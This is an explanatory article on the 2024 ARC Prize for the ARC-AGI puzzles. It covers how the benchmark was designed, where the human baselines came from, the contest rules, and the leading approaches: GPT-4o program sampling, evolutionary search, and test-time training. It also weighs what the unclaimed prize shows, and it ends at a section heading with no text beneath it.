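# The ARC Prize 2024: the $1 million challenge to reach 85% on ARC-AGI, and its outcome

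## What did the prize ask for, and what did its founders predict?

The ARC Prize 2024 was a public competition to write a program that could solve a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (originally ARC, now ARC-AGI-1). François Chollet, the Google AI researcher who had devised the puzzles, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched it on 11 June 2024. They offered more than $1 million, with the largest share for the first open-source program to solve 85% of 100 hidden puzzles. People found most of the puzzles easy, but AI systems did badly on them, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chollet and Knoop took this gap as a sign that progress had stalled toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can efficiently pick up new skills. No one won the main prize, though in December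 2024 OpenAI's experimental o3-preview passed 85% on a similar hidden set, outside the contest's rules.

### The puzzles

Chollet published the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), together with a definition of intelligence that explains their odd design. On this definition intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner acquires skills, and the skills themselves are only its product. Schematically, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

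(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning, and generalization difficulty is how far the test departs from what the training prepared it for. A system that masters a game after millions of practice rounds has a very large denominator. A fair test therefore has to keep the denominator small and roughly equal for everyone by giving few examples, allowing no rehearsal and requiring no specialist knowledge.

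Each ARC-AGI-1 task has a few demonstration pairs, each showing an input grid of coloured cells and the output grid it should become, followed by a test input without its output. In an invented example, the rule to be inferred is to find the most common colour other than black and draw a row with one cell for each time it appears. The first pair's input is a three-by-three black grid with two blue cells and one red, and its output is a row of two blue cells. The second pair's input is a four-by-four grid with three green cells and one blue, and its output is a row of three green cells. These two pairs also fit a rule that makes the row one cell shorter than the number of coloured cells in the input. The third pair rules that out, because its input has four red cells and two blue, and its output is a row of four red cells rather than five. The test input is a six-by-six grid with five yellow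 cells and three green, so the correct output is a grid one cell high and five wide, all yellow. An answer scores only if the grid's dimensions and every cell are correct.

ARC-AGI tasks have an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs, ten possible colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver must choose both the size and the contents of the answer grid, so lucky guesses are rare. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, to account for careless mistakes and slightly ambiguous puzzles, but the 2024 contest allowed only two.

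The tasks are supposed to require only "core knowledge", the basic grasp of the world that Chollet attributes to any four- or five-year-old. It includes the idea that objects hold together, persist when something covers them and push on one another by contact. It also covers goals, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry, rotation and being inside or outside a boundary. The tasks use no language or pictures of real things. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), a launch-day interview with both founders, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that core knowledge could be separated so neatly from other experience. Some puzzles have a line that rebounds off an obstacle, and Patel pointed out that anyone who has played Pong has seen that before. Chollet answered that bouncing is elementary physics, which children learn in their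 first three or four years. The objection matters because, if people draw on years of screens and arcade games to solve the puzzles, they too have had practice.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* divides the tasks into four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400 | Easier published tasks, for building and training a system |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | Harder published tasks, for self-testing |
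| Semi-private set | 100 | Unpublished tasks for testing commercial models, added in mid-2024 |
| Private set | 100 | Hidden tasks for scoring contest entries; the 85% target applied here |

Both founders cautioned on the podcast about scores on the public sets. The tasks are on GitHub, a code-sharing site that AI companies use for training data, so a model may have seen the answers. The semi-private set reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it.

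Progress before 2024 was slow. Chollet ran a first contest in 2020 on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with about $20,000 in prizes, partly to find out whether anyone could cheat the benchmark. The winner, who went by the name icecuber, solved 20% of the hidden tasks, according to ARC Prize. The winning program searched through combinations of hand-written operations, such as moving or counting objects, for one that reproduced the demonstration pairs, and it used no language model. In 2023 two teams shared first place in a successor contest with 30%, and by early 2024 the record was about 33 or 34%. Language models on their own did far worse. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with direct prompting, which means showing the model the puzzle and asking for the output grid.

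### Where the 85% came from

Chollet told Patel that average people "scored about 85", and Knoop described 85% as the lower bound of the human average. The number seems to come from an experiment in *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), which gave 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, ten puzzles each from a pool of 40. The average score was 83.8%. But all 40 puzzles came from the easier public training set, the researchers left out any task with an output larger than 15 by 15 cells, and participants had three attempts.

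The program that won in 2020 gives a rough measure of how much easier those 40 tasks were than the hidden ones. It solved 57.5% of the 40 and only 21% of the hidden tasks, by the count Johnson and colleagues use. Part of that drop may come from its author having had the training tasks to work with. Still, the drop is large, and people's scores seem unlikely to carry over to the hidden tasks unchanged.

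They do not carry over to the public evaluation set. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with three of the same researchers, tested 1,729 people across all 800 public tasks, usually giving each person five. With three attempts, the average was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. With two attempts, as in the contest, the averages were 72.6% and 60.2%. About a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks left before finishing, and depending on how they would have done, the two-attempt evaluation average could be anywhere from 52.4% to 65.4%.

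By contrast, two people who took the private set itself scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues. The results are compatible, because nearly every puzzle is within human reach even though a typical online worker misses about four in ten of the harder ones. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the task solved it, and LeGris and colleagues warn that their averages describe how paid internet workers perform at a given rate of pay. A program at 85% would beat the typical worker by some 25 points and score about 12 points below the two testers. On launch day, Patel had said that the average person would probably be mediocre at ARC and that somebody should try to replicate the 85% figure.

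The organisers based the 85% threshold on more than the average human score. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long followed ARC, says she is not sure why they chose 85%, but connects it to the 2021 study. She also quotes their explanation that the figure was high enough to count the benchmark as solved and low enough to allow for its imperfections. That is a sensible reason to set the prize target at 85%, but a weak reason to call that score "human level".

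### The rules and the money

Entrants submitted their programs to Kaggle, which ran them on one Nvidia P100, a graphics processor roughly a tenth as fast as the H100 chips then common in AI laboratories. A program had 12 hours for 100 tasks, an average of 7.2 minutes per task. It had no internet access, which ruled out GPT-4o, Claude and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers.

Patel objected that these limits excluded the large models most people in the field were betting on. The leading entry at the time used a model with 240 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and Patel estimated that the frontier models were a thousand times bigger. Chollet thought seven minutes was plenty for puzzles this simple, but agreed that it was unclear what the biggest models could do. The organisers soon added a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for commercial models.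 It allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of computing, and ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* offers reimbursement for verified runs there but no prizes. Knoop also said the founders might raise the computing limit in the main contest if a closed model scored 50% or more.

Winners had to publish their work. If a company beat the benchmark in private, the prize would remain unclaimed until someone released a version that others could reproduce. Chollet and Knoop cared about publication at least as much as about the score. They believed the large laboratories had stopped publishing, and Chollet said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", through secrecy and by setting off a rush into language models.

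At launch Knoop announced $500,000 for the first team to reach 85% and $100,000 in progress prizes, half for the top scores and half for the best paper. Knoop also promised to increase the prize if no one beat ARC within three months. By the autumn the ARC Prize website listed a Grand Prize of $600,000 and progress prizes of $125,000, eventually divided into $50,000 for scores and $75,000 for papers. Another $300,000 of the advertised million went to ARC-AGI-Pub ($150,000), improving the benchmark ($75,000) and events ($75,000). Without an 85% score, contestants could win at most $125,000 between them.

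### Skill, intelligence and stored programs

Chollet's argument on the podcast starts from the distinction in the 2019 paper. He describes a language model as a very large memory that can interpolate between the things it stores. Training fills this memory with small reusable programs, and the model answers a question by retrieving the one that fits. More data and parameters add more programs, which makes the model useful for more things but, he argues, no more intelligent, because intelligence is what a person or machine needs when no stored program fits.

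Chollet gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. A system that had worked out the general method could handle any shift. ARC tests for this ability on a larger scale, with puzzles that are all new but can each be solved by a few simple lines of Python. Patel suggested that the models might just be bad at reading grids. Chollet replied that a model fine-tuned on some of the tasks copes well with small variations of them, so reading the grid cannot be the main difficulty.

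Chollet thought the missing component was search, which means trying combinations of basic operations until one fits the examples. Search can find a general rule from two or three examples, which ordinary training cannot, but the number of combinations grows very rapidly as programs get longer. Chollet therefore wanted a hybrid in which a neural network guides the search by suggesting where to look next. He called building this "the hard part" and considered scaling up the memory easy by comparison.

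Patel did not accept that fetching and reasoning are different in kind. People also spend years drilling algebra, and nobody calls a child who has learned it a memoriser. Human scores on IQ-style puzzles vary widely, and Patel thought models seemed to be moving up the same range as they got larger. Patel's best example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet answered that the model had presumably found a suitable template somewhere in its training data. This is the weakest part of Chollet's case, since someone could say the same of any success. Patel complained that Chollet called it interpolation whenever a model coped with novelty.

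Patel also replied that other benchmarks had looked hopeless, but models soon saturated them as their success rate on a problem rose from once in a thousand tries to once in a hundred, then once in ten. He added that his friends who were optimistic about language models agreed that scale alone was not enough. They expected reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, to supply the missing deliberation within a couple of years, and they thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet thought it would be far from straightforward and called it "an empirical question".

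### The predictions

Several of the things the founders said that day were specific enough to check:

- Chollet was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80%" within a year, that is, by June 2025, but would not rule it out.
- Patel asked whether a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) that solved ARC within a year, at 80% or whatever the average person scores, would put the field on track for AGI. Chollet said, "Quite possibly, yes." The condition was that its training data should not be "explicitly trying to anticipate" the test set.
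- Knoop did not expect anyone to reach 85% in 2024, and added: "My prior is that ARC is going to take years to solve."
- Both expected that success would need new ideas. Chollet was more definite about which: the winners would be those who merged deep learning with program search.

The founders already had some reason to worry about the first of these. Patel said during the recording that two friends had prompted Claude Opus the night before and reported scoring 25% on the public tasks. Jack Cole's team had set the existing record by briefly retraining a language model on each puzzle before answering it. Chollet welcomed that method as a form of program synthesis, so from the start there was no clear distinction between language models and the new idea that was supposed to replace them.

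The condition on the second prediction is hard to apply. Chollet accepted that a model might need some training on ARC-like material to pick up core knowledge, but he considered it cheating to generate millions of puzzles until some overlapped with the hidden ones. He ruled out "tens of millions of tasks" but did not say how many would be acceptable, or whether training on the 400 public training tasks, which exist for that purpose, would count against a model.

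## How far could GPT-4o get by writing thousands of programs?

Six days after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, announced a score of 50% on the public evaluation set. He had used GPT-4o, which scores 9% on that set with direct prompting. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes a method whose main idea is very simple. GPT-4o writes about 8,000 Python programs for each task, a computer runs them all on the demonstration pairs, and the programs that work supply the answer. Greenblatt had started a few days before Patel recorded the interview with Chollet, after a colleague suggested that he could surely beat the record with a language model. The project took him about six days and cost about $40,000.

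### The method

GPT-4o was unreliable at identifying the colours of cells in images of 8 by 8 grids, and could not do it for grids larger than 12 by 12. Greenblatt therefore gave it each grid as both an image and text. For tasks where the input and output grids were the same size, the text gave each cell's colour and a spreadsheet-style coordinate such as A7, and listed the cells in each connected shape and the cells that changed between input and output.

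The prompt began with several worked examples that Greenblatt wrote by hand, each showing the reasoning from the grids to a rule and from the rule to code. He used one set for tasks where the grid changes size and another for the rest. A typical prompt ran to about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), including the images. GPT-4o then had to reason about the new task in the same way and write a program for it. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, asking again gives a different program, and Greenblatt asked about 5,000 times per task.

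Greenblatt then took the 12 programs whose outputs were closest to the correct grids, showed GPT-4o what each had produced, and asked it to fix the code. This repair step added about 3,000 programs per task, with more attempts for the closest candidates. He skipped it for tasks that already had at least 32 working programs.

Each task has only about three demonstration pairs, so a wrong program can fit all of them by luck. Greenblatt therefore took every program that reproduced the demonstration pairs, ran it on the test input, and used the three most common outputs as his three guesses.

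### What each part added

Greenblatt measured the 50% score on 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks that he had not used for tuning. With two guesses, as in the contest, the score was 48%. The standard error is 5 points, so the score on the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. On 100 held-out tasks from the easier training set, the method scored 72%.

| Version | Programs per task | Score |
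|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Coordinates added, separate prompts by grid size | 1,024 | 27% |
| Changed cells listed as well (best prompt) | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt, more samples | 2,048 | 34% |
| Samples from four prompts pooled | 5,120 | 37% |
| Pooled samples plus repair | about 8,160 | 50% |

Pooling helped only because it added samples. Greenblatt estimated that 4,096 samples from the best prompt would also have scored 37%. Repair helped far more, and its effect surprised him. Without it, reaching 50% would have taken about 100,000 samples with the best prompt and about 1.5 million with the first.

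### How many programs would 85% take?

For the best prompt without repair, Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of samples added about 3 percentage points. Repair then fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If *s* is the score from sampling alone, the final score is

*s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.8*s*

so a doubling that adds 3 points to *s* adds only 2.4 points to the final score. On this basis Greenblatt put 70% at about 2 million samples per task. The remaining 15 points to 85% would take 15 ÷ 2.4, or a little over six more doublings, which comes to about 160 million samples. At a flat 3 points per doubling the answer would be five doublings and 67 million, but that ignores the fact that repair has less to fix as sampling improves.

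Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. This agrees well with the estimate of 160 million, which is less than one doubling higher, but neither estimate deserves much trust. The score can't keep gaining a fixed number of points per doubling, because it would eventually pass 100%, and some tasks may be so hard for GPT-4o that it almost never writes the right program. Greenblatt expected the fit to fail within ten more doublings. Ten doublings from the 2,048 samples he had for the best prompt is about 2 million, so even the 70% estimate is at the edge of the range he trusted.

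The calculation also assumes that nobody improves the model or the prompts. In the comments on the Redwood Research blog post, Greenblatt soon reported that an updated method scored 36% with two guesses, using about 256 samples per task. The original method needed about 2,000 samples per task to reach a similar score before repair.

### The disputed record

The "SoTA" in the post's title stands for "state of the art", meaning a record. Greenblatt had compared his 50% on public tasks with the previous best of 34% on private ones, assuming the two sets were about equally hard. Commenters pointed out that the system that scored 34%, built by Jack Cole's team, had scored about 52% on the public tasks. The two systems were therefore roughly level on the only set both had attempted. Greenblatt agreed, added a correction and wrote that he would not have claimed the record had he known.

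The older system might have done worse on the private tasks because they were harder or because its makers had tuned it too closely to the public ones. ARC Prize found signs of both when it tested several programs on the new semi-private set. Icecuber's winning program from 2020 scored 39% on the public evaluation set but only 17% on the semi-private one. Greenblatt's scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. Both scores were below his original 50%, probably because the verified run allowed only two guesses and used far fewer programs (2,048 per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024)).

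The 43% is the more important result. One commenter had warned that GPT-4o's training data contained the public tasks, but a model that had memorised their answers should have done much worse on unpublished ones. The 43% did not settle who held the record, because ARC Prize published no semi-private score for Cole's system.

### The leaderboard for commercial models

Greenblatt's program could not enter the main contest, but it took first place on ARC-AGI-Pub. Entrants there could spend up to $10,000 on 500 tasks (the 400 public evaluation tasks and the 100 semi-private ones), or $20 per task. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a whole entry in the main contest was allowed about $10 of computing. They also set a test for overfitting, which means fitting a program too closely to tasks its makers have seen. A score fails if the results on the public and semi-private sets differ by more than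 10 points.

Two entries passed Greenblatt's by the end of the year. One came from Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT and Cornell, who used test-time training. The other came from Jeremy Berman, a start-up founder who had read Greenblatt's post and borrowed one of its prompts. The final table for 2024 was:

| Entry | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
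| Akyürek and colleagues | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Greenblatt | 43% | 42% |
| OpenAI o1-preview, direct prompting | 18% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompting | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5, direct prompting | 4.5% | 8% |

Akyürek and colleagues' two scores, 62.8% and 47.5%, differ by 15.3 points, so their entry fails the organisers' test for overfitting. Chollet and colleagues list the entry without comment. The 47.5% is still a fair result because it comes from unpublished tasks, but the 62.8% probably overstates how well the method works.

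In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman describes a search modelled on evolution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first generation of Python programs. The computer ranks them by how many demonstration pairs they solve completely, then by how many cells they get right. The best become "parents", and Claude revises each several times to make the next generation. The search runs for up to four generations and produces at most 500 programs per task.

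Simple ranking can throw away useful ideas. Suppose 30 programs solve the first two demonstration pairs and only one other program solves the third. Keeping only the top ten would discard the program that solves the third pair. Berman therefore also ran a second track, which put several parent programs into one prompt. For each pair that any program had solved, the prompt included at least one parent that solved it.

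Berman tested whether several generations work better than one on 60 training tasks, with 200 programs per task. A single generation of 200 solved 42 tasks, and four generations of 50 solved 45. The three-task difference could easily be chance, though Berman took it as confirmation that several generations help. Greenblatt's jump from 37% to 50% is much better evidence that repairing programs works better than writing more of them from scratch.

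ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a cost of $2,900 for Berman's entry and $40,000 for Greenblatt's. The comparison is unfair to Greenblatt, since $40,000 was his estimate for the whole project, including development. Even so, Berman scored ten points more with a quarter as many programs per task. Some of that improvement must be due to Berman's use of Claude, which also beats GPT-4o under direct prompting.

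### Scaling or program synthesis?

Greenblatt thought his result contradicted Chollet's view that language models learn nothing once their training is over. He argued that at least one of these three claims must be false:

1. Scoring 50% on the harder ARC tasks requires at least a little learning on each task.
2. Choosing among a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
3. Language models never learn while they are running.

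Greenblatt rejected the third. He argued that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work, so GPT-4o's attempts must already be close to the right answer. To get that close, he reasoned, the model must have learned something from the examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Greenblatt added that GPT-4o does it far less well than people do, since it needed thousands of attempts.

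Chollet could reject either claim. Knoop and Chollet (2024) argue in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that what looks like in-context learning is a model retrieving memorised programs that match the prompt. On that view, the second claim is false because the adaptation happens in the search, which puts thousands of retrieved fragments through a test that only the right combination passes. The first claim is also doubtful. Together, the entries to the 2020 contest solved 49% of the private set, nearly all by brute-force search through hand-written operations, so half of the tasks may need no learning. Greenblatt had anticipated this objection and thought it applied much less to his method, which searched ordinary Python rather than a small language built for the puzzles. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how GPT-4o got its score as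 well as on the score itself.

Chollet also disputed that this was a victory for scale. In a reply that a commenter relayed under Greenblatt's post, he said that a language model combined with a code interpreter is obviously "neurosymbolic", meaning that it joins a neural network to explicit symbolic rules. Writing many programs, running each one and keeping those that work is program synthesis, with the language model guiding the search. Chollet had recommended this hybrid on the podcast, and he and his colleagues classify Greenblatt's entry as an example of it.

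Greenblatt answered that if any use of Python counts as neurosymbolic, the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary isn't interesting. Human programmers also do much worse without an interpreter. Another commenter replied that the claim is still meaningful, because a language model that returned the correct grids without running any code would refute it.

Chollet has the stronger argument about the label. But on the podcast he had called building the hybrid "the hard part", and one engineer took six days to build a version that solved nearly half of the tasks, with a model anyone could pay to use. The difficulty may lie in solving the rest.

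Other readers thought Greenblatt deserved the credit. They argued that he had studied the benchmark, devised a strategy and given part of the work to GPT-4o, which could not have come up with the strategy itself. Greenblatt partly agreed. He said most of his effort went into prompts and ways of displaying the grids, which he compared to teaching a student and to giving a blind person tools to see with. He also conceded that this kind of effort could raise ARC scores a great deal without helping on more realistic tasks, so he thought the benchmark was a poor measure of progress towards transformative AI.

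Later work suggests that the model and the search both matter a great deal. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes an evolutionary method that doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the 2024 puzzles. The method reached 34% with models that anyone can download and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt also made five forecasts in the post. Several use the typical Mechanical Turk worker's score on the public evaluation set as a threshold. Nobody had measured that score at the time, and he guessed it was about 70%. LeGris and colleagues later found a somewhat lower score of 64.2% with three attempts.

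- **70%** that three top machine-learning engineers could get GPT-4o past the typical worker, given a year, $10 million of computing and permission to retrain the model. The finished system would have to cost less than $100 per task to run.
- **35%** that they would reach 85% under the same conditions.
- **60%** that his own method, with minor changes, would pass the typical worker on a next-generation model such as GPT-5. This assumed a model with much better basic vision, for example one scoring above 85% on the hard part of Vibe-Eval, a test of image understanding.
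- **30%** that the method would reach 85% on such a model.
- **80%** that next-generation multimodal models would "substantially advance performance on ARC-AGI". Greenblatt did not say how large an advance would count.

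## How did the contest end, and why was the prize not paid?

The main contest closed on 10 November 2024 with the best entry almost 30 points short of the Grand Prize. According to ARC Prize (2024), 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries, and the record on the private set had risen from 33% to 55.5% in five months. The organisers divided the $50,000 for top scores among five teams:

| Place | Team | Private set | Prize |
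|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI, Jack Cole's team, scored the 55.5% and already held the record when the contest began. Winners had to publish their code and MindsAI chose not to, so the ARChitects took first prize with a score two points lower. ARC Prize conceded that a prize for open code did not suit well-funded start-ups, at least seven of which had changed their plans to work on the puzzles. First place was worth $25,000, a small sum for a company that hopes to build a business on its method.

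### How the winning entry worked

The ARChitects got much of their score from test-time training, which Cole had pioneered on these puzzles. In *The LLM ARChitect*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann describe a program built around Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. They ran it on two Nvidia T4 chips, which Kaggle also made available to entrants.

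The team first simplified the model's input. An ordinary language model has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and may combine two or three neighbouring digits into one token, which is inconvenient when each digit represents a coloured cell. The team cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens or fewer and encoded each cell as a separate token.

Next they trained the model on ARC-like tasks, using their own hardware. The version that scored 53.5% was trained on about 368,000 examples. Most came from Re-ARC, a set of programs that generate new grids for the 400 public training tasks without adding new rules. The rest came from the public evaluation set and from ConceptARC, a collection of 176 similar puzzles.

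The test-time training took place on Kaggle, after the program had received the hidden tasks. The program could train on each task's demonstration pairs without seeing the answers it had to supply. It showed the model the pairs in sequence, had it predict the output grids, and adjusted the model's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the correct grids.

Three pairs are very little to train on, so the program also makes altered copies of each task. It rotates or mirrors every grid, swaps colours consistently throughout the task, or changes the order of the pairs. None of these changes affects the underlying rule. For example, if the rule is to draw a box around the largest shape, it still applies after every grid is rotated and blue is changed to green.

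This retraining took about 5 hours and 20 minutes of the 12 hours allowed. The team split the hidden tasks into two halves, one for each chip, and retrained a copy of the model on each half. They had tried retraining the model separately for each task, but that took too long and raised the score only slightly.

The retrained model then writes an answer cell by cell, giving each choice a probability, and the probability of a whole grid is the product of these. The program explores the possible continuations and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below a cutoff, for example 5%. The product can only shrink as the grid grows, so this never loses a grid that would have finished above the cutoff, whereas drawing answers at random can repeat the same grid and miss a good one. No more than 20 grids can each have a probability above 5%, so the list stays short. The program repeats the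 search on 8 to 16 altered versions of the task.

Finally, it has to choose two answers from the list. A correct answer should still look right to the model when the whole task is upside down, so the program scores each candidate *s* by

*P*₁(*s*) × *P*₂(*s*) × … × *P*₈(*s*)

where *P*ᵢ(*s*) is the probability the model gives the candidate after the *i*-th alteration of both the task and the answer. Suppose there were only two versions, and a wrong grid had a probability of 60% in one and 5% in the other, while the right grid had 30% in both. The wrong grid has the higher average, 32.5% against 30%. But the right grid has the higher product, 9% against 3%, because multiplying punishes an answer that looks bad from any angle. The model reads a grid as one long string of cells, so it can miss a mistake in a vertical line that becomes obvious once the line is horizontal.

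The scoring rule made a large difference. The candidates included the correct grid for about 80 of the 100 public evaluation tasks that the team had kept out of training. Choosing the two grids with the highest single probabilities solved 60.5 tasks, adding the eight probabilities for each grid solved 65, and multiplying them solved 72.5.

The score fell sharply, from 72.5% there to 53.5% on the private set. Franzen and colleagues acknowledge that training on the other 300 public evaluation tasks may have raised the first score slightly. The private tasks may also be harder. ARC Prize had anecdotal evidence that the private, semi-private and public sets differed in difficulty for people.

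### How much did the retraining add?

A separate experiment shows more clearly what retraining contributes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tested another 8-billion-parameter model, which they had already trained on ARC-like puzzles. It solved 18.3% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. With test-time training and a vote among its answers to altered versions of each task, it solved 47.1%, though some of that gain came from the voting.

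They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 1-billion-parameter model and 80 tasks. The full method solved 29 tasks. They print this as 29%, but they also describe a loss of 16 tasks as 55%, which works only if 29 is a count. Without rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies in training, the model solved 16 fewer tasks. In the full method, each demonstration pair takes a turn as the test while the others serve as its demonstrations. Training on isolated pairs instead lost 11 tasks, so the model seems to benefit from practice at inferring a task's rule from examples, beyond seeing more inputs matched with outputs. Sharing one set of adjustments across all tasks lost 7, a bigger drop than the ARChitects found.

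Chollet and colleagues reported that no direct-prediction system without test-time training had passed 11%. That figure seems too low, because *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists a score of 18% on the private set for a small direct-prediction model with no retraining. That score is still far below 53.5%.

### Writing programs and predicting grids

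Li and colleagues won the contest's $50,000 first prize for papers with a paper comparing two ways to solve a task, induction and transduction. Induction is another name for program synthesis, the approach Greenblatt and Berman took. Transduction predicts the output grid directly, as the ARChitects' model did. Li's team trained one model for each method, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model and using the same kind of synthetic puzzles.

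On the public evaluation set, induction solved 38% of tasks, transduction with test-time training solved 43%, and the two together solved 56.75%. They are easy to combine because a computer can check a program against the demonstration pairs. If one of the programs fits, the system uses its output. Otherwise it uses the predicted grid, which it can't check. In an earlier test, about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations still gave the wrong answer.

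Any two neural networks will solve somewhat different tasks because training involves chance. To check whether chance explained the differences, Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind from different random starting points. Models tended to solve the same tasks as others of their own kind, but not the same tasks as models of the other kind. The models that wrote programs were better at counting and at combining several rules, while those that predicted the answer directly were better at loose visual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

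Direct prediction and program search each seem to have passed 50% alone. Chollet and colleagues had concluded that only a combination of the two could compete for the top score, because neither had passed about 40% by itself. They listed the ARChitects among the teams that combined them, but the team's paper, by Franzen and colleagues, describes only direct prediction. Berman's account of his entry, which scored 53.6% on the public leaderboard, describes only program search.

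Combining direct prediction with program writing also did little under the contest's computing limits. To run their system on Kaggle, Li and colleagues had to cut the number of programs from 20,000 per task to a few hundred. On the private set, direct prediction then scored 18%, programs 4%, and the two together 19%. The combination helped more when more computing was available, though better test-time training reduced the difference between the methods. Li and colleagues' direct-prediction model originally solved 42.2% of the tasks that their program-writing model could solve, and Akyürek and colleagues raised this to 73.5% with their own test-time training. Adding programs still raised their score on the public evaluation set from 53% to about 62%.

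Both papers relied on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and Chollet had warned that mass-producing training puzzles could amount to cheating. Li and colleagues used 400,000, most of which a language model made by recombining 160 hand-written solutions to public training tasks. They argue that the 160 solutions are the real training data and compare the rest to dreaming. This fairly describes where the puzzles came from, but some could still resemble hidden tasks. For this reason, the ARChitects left out every artificial set except Re-ARC in a later paper.

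### Did the unclaimed prize show that no solution existed?

ARC Prize thought the outcome was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist", because five months of scrutiny with $1 million on offer had not produced one. Chollet and colleagues drew the same conclusion in their technical report. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to claim the prize if a solution had existed.

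The argument is reasonable for a method that a few skilled people could build with a small model, because one of the 1,430 teams would probably have found it. It is very weak for the large AI companies. A company whose method needed a huge model could not enter, and one with an efficient method would have had to publish it to win $600,000, so the prize would probably have gone unclaimed whether or not such a company had a solution. OpenAI announced o3-preview's score less than six weeks after the contest closed.

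The contest also lasted only five months, and scores were still rising at the end. At the deadline, the ARChitects were still running a model that had also trained on 200,000 of Li and colleagues' artificial puzzles. The run finished too late to count, but it scored 56.5%, higher than MindsAI's score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a result that complicates the organisers' own conclusion. A large ensemble of the contest's low-compute entries could score 81% on the private set, so the contestants between them already had methods for about four-fifths of the tasks. A contestant could not necessarily have entered this ensemble and come within four points of the prize. Running many entries takes many times the computing that one entry was allowed, and ARC Prize did not explain how the ensemble chose its answers. If a task counted as solved whenever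 any entry had solved it, 81% is an upper limit, because a real program must pick its two guesses without knowing which entry is right.

The organisers reported other flaws in the private set that raise doubts about what the scores mean. One was that the brute-force programs of 2020 had, between them, already solved 49 of the 100 tasks. A program that solved only those 49 would have finished 4.5 points behind the winner. The ARChitects' program may not have solved the same tasks, but its score alone is poor evidence that it could do more than brute force. A score of 85% would have been much better evidence, because it requires solving at least 36 tasks that the 2020 programs had not solved.

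The private set had also stayed the same since 2019, and ARC Prize estimated that it had been used to score submissions on the order of 10,000 times. Each time, a team could learn whether its latest change had helped on those 100 tasks. The ARChitects, for example, used higher probability cutoffs in the contest than on the public tasks because these worked better on Kaggle. This was sensible, but it meant adjusting the program to the hidden tasks. Some of the gains from such changes will be luck, since the standard error of a score near 50% on 100 tasks is about 5 points. This flaw supports the organisers' case, because it suggests that the contestants were even further from 85% than their scores implied.

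The unclaimed prize is therefore decent evidence that nobody outside the large companies had an efficient solution by November 2024, but much weaker evidence that a solution needed a fundamentally new idea. The organisers later moved some way towards this view. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote that accuracy on puzzles of this format was now "primarily bottlenecked by engineering", and that efficiency still required new ideas.

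### A forecast that missed by 1.5 points

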